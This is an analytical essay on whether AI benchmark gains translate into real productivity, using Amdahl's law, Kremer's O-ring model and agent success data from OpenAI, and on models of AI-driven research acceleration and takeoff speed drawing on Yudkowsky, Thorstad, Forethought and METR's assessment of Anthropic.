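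The patent figures suggest that exceptionally able people are much more likely than average to hold patents but make up a small share of patent holders. If 1% of ten million adults hold patents, there are 100,000 patent holders. The top 1 in 10,000 by ability would be 1,000 people. If 15% of them held patents, as in the American project, they would be 15 times as likely as the average adult to hold one, but those 150 people would be only 0.15% of all patent holders. These counts don't show who is responsible for the most valuable discoveries, because they treat every patent and every inventor alike, although one member of the Duke group held 43 patents and a few inventions are worth far more than the rest.

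Exceptional people make up a small share of patent holders partly because there are so few of them. An AI company wouldn't face that limit, since it could train one exceptional AI scientist and run many copies of it. But the copies would probably share blind spots, so a thousand of them might discover less than a thousand equally able people who think differently from one another.

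## Whether better AI test results become more useful work

In a test, an AI system gets a self-contained task and a program marks the answer. At work, the same task is usually part of a larger job. Someone has to decide that the task needs doing, check the result and combine it with other people's work, and the result has to be useful to a customer or colleague. An AI system can therefore get much better at the task while the whole job improves only a little.

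### The parts of a job that AI leaves alone

Suppose AI makes 80% of a job ten times faster and leaves the rest alone. If the job used to take 100 hours, the first part now takes 8 hours and the rest still takes 20, so the whole job takes 28 hours and runs about 3.6 times faster. Computer designers call this calculation Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains if part of each program has to run in sequence. In general:

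overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*f*)

Here *s* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *f* is how many times faster that share becomes.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI's share 10 times faster | AI's share 100 times faster | AI's share instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

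If AI can do only 80% of the job, making it faster brings steeply diminishing returns. Going from ten times faster than people to a hundred times faster raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8, and no further improvement in speed can raise it above 5. Increasing AI's share of the job has a much larger effect. When AI works a hundred times faster, raising its share from 80% to 95% more than triples the overall speed-up, and raising it from 95% to 99% triples it again. Once AI's part takes almost no time, the overall speed-up is roughly one divided by the share left to people.

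In the 100-hour example, the work that AI doesn't speed up grows from 20% of the working time to 71%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) predicts a similar shift at the company, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks. It adds that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

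The formula assumes that people keep doing the same job in the same way. If experiments become easy to set up, a researcher may run fifty instead of carefully choosing five. A manager can also move people from the automated work to the remaining work. Both changes would raise output by more than the formula predicts, but only to the extent that easy work can replace hard work and extra people can help with what remains.

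### When every part has to work

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of work in which reliability matters more than speed, in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a simple version of the model, a product is worth something only if every task that goes into it succeeds:

expected output = *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

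*B* is the value of a finished product, *n* is the number of tasks, and each *q* is the chance that one task succeeds. The multiplication is the same as in the formula for long tasks, except that different people and machines may do different parts.

When a project succeeds only if every part does, the value of better AI depends on how reliable the other parts are. Suppose a project has ten parts and AI does one. If each of the other nine succeeds 90% of the time, raising AI's reliability from 90% to 99.9% raises the project's chance of success from 35% to 39%. If each of the others succeeds 99% of the time, the same improvement raises it from 82% to 91%. Kremer used this effect to explain why highly skilled workers tend to work together, since a careful worker adds the most value when colleagues are careful too.

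A gain in reliability also matters more when AI does more of the project's parts. Raising reliability on each part from 90% to 99% multiplies the project's chance of success by 1.1 if AI does one part, by 1.6 if it does five and by 2.6 if it does all ten.

OpenAI's September report describes AI research in similar terms. Researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch problems during training and add the improvement to a main model. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. Much other work is less fragile, because people can repair a faulty part or deliver the product without it.

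### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives figures on real work that researchers handed to AI agents, grouping tasks by how long a person would probably need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human intervention.

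| Estimated human time | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The gains are similar in percentage points, at 23 and 22, but agents' odds of success rose more on the longer tasks (3.6-fold) than on the shorter ones (2.9-fold).

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Udinmwen's TechRadar article (2026) about the report gives the second figure as a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because a task counts against the agent if a person had to step in, even if the agent then finished it. OpenAI's September report, which also counted assisted successes, found that more than half of the successful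 four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months had involved at least one intervention.

The rise from March to October doesn't show how much the agents improved, because researchers chose which tasks to delegate. Suppose the agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring goes from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks and the rest are coding, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% even though the agents are no better at either kind of task.

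Changes in delegation can also hide progress. As researchers come to trust agents, they may give them harder tasks of the same length, which lowers the success rate for any given level of ability. OpenAI's September report found that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on. It isn't clear which effect was larger between March and October, and the company cautioned that changes in delegation could account for some of the difference. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving old and new agents the same sample of real tasks.

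In mid-August, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By October, they averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If an agent's workday produced as much as a person's, a researcher with agents would produce nearly seven times as much as one without.

A survey of 101 people at OpenAI suggests a much smaller gain. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents. If output is proportional to headcount, a team that produces the same amount with 60% of its people gets about 1.7 times as much from each person. The bottleneck formula gives the same gain if AI makes 44% of the work ten times faster. The question was hypothetical, and people may judge such trades badly, but their answers come closer to measuring usefulness than the number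 of hours agents run.

### Naam's comparison of test results with real tasks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that charts based on METR's tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compared test-based time horizons with data OpenAI and Google published on agents' success on tasks inside the companies. The test-based figures came from converting models' scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability into METR horizons.

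*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives Naam's estimates of the real horizons as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. At 80% success, the test-based horizons for the same models were 41 times as long as the real one at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, implied horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's real one.

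Naam also argues that the gap is widening. The estimated test-based horizon for the leading models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. These ratios are larger than 33 and 41 partly because they compare the companies' data with the best models available rather than the models that produced the data.

According to Naam, test designers favour tasks that a program can mark, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. METR agrees that this makes AI look more capable than it would be in real work, so the two disagree mainly about how much. On its page about time horizons, METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

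One reply to Naam is that some real tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make a wrong idea work, or to find a bug that doesn't exist. METR's tests contain far fewer such tasks, since people have completed most of them. If 15% of the tasks at a company are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with a steepness of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 94% horizon is a sixteenth of it, so the impossible tasks would make the measured 80% horizon four times too short. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

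Nobody has published the share of OpenAI's delegated tasks that a skilled person would also fail. Researchers could use that figure to remove the effect of those tasks from the comparison. But a company still wastes money when an agent spends hours on an impossible task without recognising the problem.

Another reply is that converting high scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons requires extrapolation, because METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had before November. ErnestScribbler found that METR's own estimates could also be 2.3 times too long or too short. If they were that much too long, Naam's ratio for OpenAI would fall from 33 to 14, and a fourfold error from impossible tasks would reduce it further, to between three and four. But other errors could raise the ratio. Counting people's failed attempts, for instance, raised METR's horizons by 28% to 47%.

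The two sets of data may also measure task length differently. METR times people who have never seen the project, while OpenAI's estimates concern work in its own research organisation, where people know the code. If a newcomer needs three times as long as an insider, a task that takes nine hours by METR's measure would take three by OpenAI's, and the horizons would differ threefold even if agents were equally good at both sets of tasks.

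Naam also responds to the objection that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders cannot test this because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

Whether real horizons are growing slowly depends on the success rate. Drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths for the two groups, gives these horizons:

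| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% matches Naam's adjusted estimate for OpenAI. The 80% horizon hardly grew in seven months, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in METR's latest tests, which would multiply horizons by 3.9 over the same period. Growth on real tasks therefore lagged moderately behind growth on tests at 50% success, and badly at 80%.

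These horizons are rough because a curve with two adjustable numbers will pass through any two points, and both 80% figures are for tasks much shorter than two hours. Changes in delegation could explain the contrast between the rows. The contrast would also arise if many tasks were impossible or badly specified, because agents would then fail even some very short tasks.

Naam is right that a test-based horizon of a day or more doesn't mean agents reliably finish a day's work inside a company. The ratio of 33 is much less certain. It combines the difference between clean and messy tasks with differences in how researchers chose the tasks, timed them and counted failures. It also applies to a success rate that impossible tasks would strongly affect.

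### Tasks that need judgment

OpenAI's figures cover the work researchers chose to delegate, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' work in the September report. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR looked directly at AI research tasks that need judgment, two of which Newsroom America describes. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

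The models had nonetheless improved at designing tests. METR rated a year-old model's designs as "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". The newer designs were still not useful, much as improving the frost forecast from 50% to 60% accuracy saved the grower no money. A further gain of the same size could make a design useful enough to save a researcher days of work.

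There is too little evidence to say when that might happen. Faisal notes that METR has few judgment tasks and that most of the human completion times in its new set are estimates. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread through the economy gradually, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

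Earlier evaluations show the same unevenness within individual models. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research. METR based the comparison mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic.

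People at OpenAI report similar weaknesses. According to The Rundown AI, interviewees criticised agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", meaning large amounts of poor work. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

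Weak judgment can limit the value of strong technical skill. Suppose an agent carries out any experiment perfectly, but only one in ten of the experiments it chooses is worth running. If computing power is plentiful, making the agent faster still produces more useful results. If computing power is scarce, each poor experiment uses computing power that a better one could have used, and the agent may be more useful if a person chooses the experiments.

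### More output at one stage and less at the next

Studies of programmers and scientists let us compare how much AI adds at successive stages of the same work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

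The steady share of reversals is some evidence that developers didn't meet the target by submitting worse code. But they could have met it by splitting their work into smaller changes or making changes that mattered less. Twice as many pull requests with the same share of reversals also means twice as many changes that someone has to find and undo.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a second study, in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

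The bottleneck formula can account for the first drop. If coding had taken about 36% of the time needed for a release, AI that made coding 2.8 times faster and changed nothing else would raise releases by 30%. The rest of the time might have gone to planning, testing, review and reaching agreement with colleagues. Another possible explanation is that developers also used AI to write code they never meant to release.

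The second drop has a different cause. Users have limited time and may already have software that does what they need, so more releases may not lead to more use. Still, download counts miss some of the value of new software, because a program that a company writes for its own staff may save a lot of work and never appear in a public count.

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and concluded that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said that it had shrunk.

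Science can speed up even as the backlog of untested ideas grows. A laboratory that used to think of 20 hypotheses a year and test 10 might now think of 100 and test 15. It would run 50% more tests, though it would leave 85 ideas untested instead of 10. The extra ideas help most if the scientists, or their AI systems, can tell which 15 are the most promising, and that again takes judgment. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI systems, took part in it.

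In all three studies, AI increased the amount of work done at the stage where people used it most. Two of the studies also looked at later stages, where the gain was smaller or unfinished work piled up. Lower error rates in writing code or proposing hypotheses would not remove these limits. AI would have to get better at reviewing, testing and choosing, or people would have to reorganise the work so that those stages took less time.

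### Mathematics in 2026

AI had a much more visible effect on mathematics in 2026, when it settled problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions built from polynomials (expressions such as *x*² + 3*xy*). The Jacobian determinant of such a function describes how it stretches space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always undo the first.

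By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. A computer can check such an example by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means the function has no inverse.

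The other example is the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science since 2002. It implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture in October, with a version that the program Lean can check line by line. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

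These results suggest that AI is useful for more than routine tasks. Yet the public models that METR evaluated couldn't design a useful test of AI. OpenAI's proof came from an internal model, which may be more capable than the public ones, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether AI can complete it.

Quick checking plausibly explains the difference, because it helps both in training and in use. During reinforcement learning, a program can mark millions of attempted proofs. When mathematicians use the finished model, a checker makes it useful even if it rarely succeeds. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 95%, and the checker will pick it out. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to read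 300 attempts, nearly all of them wrong.

Checking time also determines whether delegating ordinary work saves time. Suppose an agent succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks, and a person has to do the whole task whenever it fails. Not counting checking, the agent saves an average of 1.4 hours per task. If checking takes half an hour, delegating still saves almost an hour, but if checking takes an hour and a half, delegating wastes time. At 99% success and half an hour of checking, delegating saves about 2.5 hours. Perfect accuracy would save only about two minutes more, unless people trusted the agent enough to stop checking.

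But quick checking cannot be the whole explanation. Engineers can quickly test whether code for running a model works, yet OpenAI's agents finished only a quarter of tasks involving such code without help. Programmers in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study could also test their code, but releases rose far less than coding activity.

One reason is that a proof is closer to a finished product than a piece of code is. A correct proof establishes its theorem without depending on customers or colleagues. A program can pass every automatic test and still be hard to maintain, duplicate something that exists or solve a problem that no one has. In Kremer's terms, a proof has fewer parts that someone else has to get right. AI's success in mathematics therefore probably depends on checks that are quick and cover almost everything that makes the result valuable.

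The comparison is also uneven because mathematicians hear about the problems that AI solved, whereas OpenAI's success rates include the tasks that its agents failed. If AI systems attempted thousands of open problems and solved a few dozen, their success rate in mathematics might be lower than their rate on research tasks at OpenAI. One famous theorem can be worth many failures, particularly when failures waste only computing power, but an agent that failed as often on a company's everyday tasks would be useless.

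Even in mathematics, checking can take time. OpenAI's October release included formal versions of many, but not all, of its proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. People who want to use or extend a result also need to understand it, and a computer can confirm that a proof is correct without helping them do so. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. By that standard, progress in mathematics is also limited by how fast people can understand the proofs AI produces.

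## What the shape of these returns implies for takeoff speed

When AI systems do AI research, progress in AI adds to the resources available for further progress. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Whether an explosion would follow depends on how much research each improvement takes and how much extra research it makes possible.

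### A model with two exponents

Let *S* be the quality of AI software and *R* the total research effort that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

*S* = *R*^*r*

research effort per year = *S*^*k*

In the model, AI systems do all the research and the supply of chips stays constant. Each time cumulative research doubles, software quality doubles *r* times. Each time software quality doubles, yearly research effort doubles *k* times.

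Substituting the first equation into the second gives a yearly effort of *R*^(*rk*). If *rk* is 1, yearly effort is proportional to the research already done, so research grows by a constant percentage each year, like savings at a fixed interest rate, and *S* doubles at regular intervals. If *rk* is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as research accumulates, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If *rk* is below 1, the rate falls and each doubling takes longer.

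The table shows both cases for an *r* of 1.2, if the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of *S* | Months taken if *k* = 1 (*rk* = 1.2) | Months taken if *k* = 0.5 (*rk* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 |
| 7th | 3.0 | 24 |
| 10th | 2.1 | 48 |
| All ten together | 38 | 210 |

When *k* is 1, the model reaches infinite quality after about 55 months. No real system can do this, so one of the exponents would have to fall before then. When *k* is 0.5, *S* grows as the cube of time. It never levels off, but a thousandfold improvement takes more than 17 years instead of about three.

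Research gets harder at the same rate in both columns, since with an *r* of 1.2 each doubling of *S* takes 78% more research than the one before. The outcomes differ because research effort grows faster than the difficulty in only one column. Even with an *r* of 0.5, where each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, progress accelerates if *k* is above 2. With an *r* of 5, progress slows if *k* is below 0.2. Diminishing returns to research therefore don't determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

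### How the value of accuracy enters

The effect of accuracy on capability enters the model through *k*. Suppose that doubling *S* has the same effect as doubling training compute. Under the corrected scaling law, this cuts the removable loss by 12%. If step errors fall by the same proportion, a system can finish tasks that are about 13% longer. If research effort rises in proportion to task length, *k* is only 0.18.

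By contrast, METR's time horizons rose 91-fold up to Claude Opus 4.5 while effective computing power, by Epoch AI's estimates, rose about 750-fold, which would make *k* about 0.68. Better software can also reduce the computing power needed to run a model, so that the same chips run more copies. The table compares these possibilities, again with an *r* of 1.2.

| Effect of doubling *S* | Research effort multiplies by | *k* | *rk* |
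|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks lengthen as the scaling law implies | 1.13 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Tasks lengthen as METR's horizons did | 1.6 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Twice as many copies run, all equally useful | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Twice as many copies run, and tasks lengthen as METR's horizons did | 3.2 | 1.68 | 2.02 |

Task length is a crude stand-in for research effort, and extra copies of one model may duplicate one another's work. But the table shows that the same improvement in software can lead to a rapid acceleration or hardly any, depending on *k*, that is, on how much a slightly better researcher is worth.

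*k* also changes as AI improves. In the earlier 100-hour job, making AI 1% faster at first saved 0.8% of the total time, but only 0.29% once AI was working ten times faster. A bottleneck lowers *k* in the same way, until AI learns to do the remaining work.

### The case for strong returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) identified the central question as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve its intelligence. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, enough to double the neutron level every two minutes and multiply it by about 16,000 in the 28 minutes before the physicists shut the reactor down.

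The growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a multiplier of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay between generations can therefore matter as much as the multiplier. The comparison with software isn't exact, because a reactor with a multiplier of 1 runs at a steady level, while software with an *rk* of 1 still grows exponentially.

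Yudkowsky's case for strong returns relies partly on human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more natural selection, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't take ten times as long. He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI system could make the equivalent changes to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than human civilisation's.

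The evolutionary evidence counts against the view that returns to better minds collapse just below the human level. It is less informative about *r*, because brains grew a great deal over the same period, so the gains came from more hardware as well as better design, and because natural selection is a very different process from research. Yudkowsky himself calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. The reinvestment argument is stronger, but it shows only that AI has a feedback loop that people lacked, not that the loop's product exceeds 1.

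He also set out the opposing view, which he called an intelligence fizzle. For many problems in computer science, equal gains in performance take exponentially more computing power, so an AI that puts work *w* into improving itself gains only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the gain is 6.91 units (using natural logarithms). Adding those 6.91 units to the work raises the gain to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

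That calculation assumes that each unit of performance yields one unit of research output. If output instead grows exponentially with performance, the exponential cancels the logarithm and output is a power of *w*, as in the example built on Altman's claims. Whether progress fizzles therefore depends on how much better performance increases research output, as well as on how hard performance is to improve.

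### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that believers in an intelligence explosion assume extraordinary rates of growth without strong enough evidence. Exponential growth is often too slow for what they describe. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Many therefore assume faster growth, like that in the first column of the doubling table. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence has doubled after 7.5 months, grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and become infinite after 18.

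Thorstad's main objection is that research productivity falls as researchers use up the easier ideas. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of computer chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put much more labour and money into the work.

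In the two-exponent model, however, the chip figures imply a high *r*. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. Research effort had to rise 18-fold, or about four doublings, to make up for the fall in productivity. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so *r* was about 5. Chip progress still didn't explode, because *k* was small. Faster chips helped engineers design the next ones, but companies still needed more engineers and new factories. AI software could differ from chips in this respect, since better AI can do the engineers' work.

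Thorstad also argues that progress can stall at whichever necessary part improves most slowly, and that better hardware brings slow gains in intelligence. If intelligence had grown in proportion to chip capacity, it would have risen about 33-million-fold in 50 years, and he asks what such a claim could mean. Thompson, Ge and Manso found that exponential increases in inputs brought roughly linear gains, which supports his point about hardware. Thorstad's two arguments concern *k* more than *r*, and they are harder to answer than the argument from falling productivity.

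He also argues that even if *rk* is above 1 today, that is weak evidence that the acceleration will last through the many doublings needed to produce superintelligence. World population, for example, grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that, if the accelerating trend continued, the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

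### Estimates of the return to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated *r* from the history of AI and related software. For each field, it compared how often efficiency doubled with how often research effort doubled, usually measuring effort by the number of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
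| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Epoch AI made all these estimates except the last, which Forethought regards as very rough. The image-recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI, but its range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes values below 1.

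Forethought raised its overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because the studies measured how little computing power a system needed to reach a fixed standard, which leaves out new abilities, and because several kinds of improvement multiply one another. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power, whereas the estimate is for progress with a constant supply.

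These figures are closer to *rk* than to *r* alone. Forethought counts a new ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would. This definition fixes *k* at 1 and moves the uncertainty about the value of better systems into *r*. The upward adjustment for new abilities, perhaps a factor of two, is therefore a judgment about the link from accuracy to capability, and no data set in the report measures it.

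AI software could improve quickly even if each doubling took longer than the last. Suppose AI has just taken over all AI research and software first doubles in one month. With an *r* of 0.7 and a *k* of 1, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. Forethought compares this with the current yearly growth in AI capacity from all sources, but the 30-fold improvement would start from systems that could already do any AI research task. With an *r* of 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the third 12, and the modelled level of software becomes infinite within three months.

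### Computing power and time for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of the amount of thinking multiplied by the square root of the number of experiments. If doubling *S* doubles the thinking but leaves the experiments unchanged, effort rises by only 41%. That makes *k* 0.5, the value that turned acceleration into a slowdown in the first table. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, *k* falls to zero once there are enough AI researchers to plan every experiment the chips can run.

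Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a training run needs half as much, the same chips can do twice as many runs, and *k* returns to 1. Researchers could also learn from smaller runs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Large numbers of AI workers might find bugs before a run starts and stop each run as soon as its result is clear.

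The reply works only if experiments that use little compute remain informative. With an *r* of 1.2, *k* has to exceed 0.83, so each doubling of *S* would have to allow about 1.6 times as many useful experiments. The number of useful experiments may hardly rise if the important questions concern only the largest models, which use most of the available chips however efficient they are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave conflicting answers, so the question remains open.

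A constant supply of chips could also lower *r*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites evidence that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for pre-training by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. If many improvements help only in larger training runs, software progress will slow when the runs stop growing.

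Training the largest models also often takes several months. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. A 30-fold gain could make a run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that if developers don't shorten the runs, the length of the development cycle limits how fast progress can accelerate. If each improvement leads to another 1.2 times as large one cycle later, the extra progress takes at least 3.8 cycles to double, however fast the research is within each cycle. With three-month cycles, that is about 11 months.

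### How much research one better model adds

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to test whether AI progress can accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Acceleration requires the product to exceed 1. They put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Each extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

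Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. In the two-exponent model, this makes *k* about 0.56, and *rk* is also about 0.56 if *r* is 1.

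The estimate is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated their gains. Also, if research depends on computing power too, making engineers more productive raises research effort less than proportionally. But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend, and the paper says the return has been increasing. In a July note (METR 2026), two members of the team call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

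Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions later informal reports from Anthropic of a higher gain, roughly 12-fold, from its internal models. That would just meet the threshold if those models scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The difference is presumably larger, though, and each extra point raises the gain they would need.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

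METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

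Other ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR concludes that progress on well-specified tasks is probably about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

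METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full version, notes that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are among the missing parts. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards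 Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The published scores support the doubling, but the 80% figure and the absence of bottlenecks depend on METR's judgment.

To speed up its models' progress by a given factor, Anthropic must speed up its researchers by a larger one. Cotra estimates that software has to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because growth in training compute supplies the rest. If thinking and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much thinking. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

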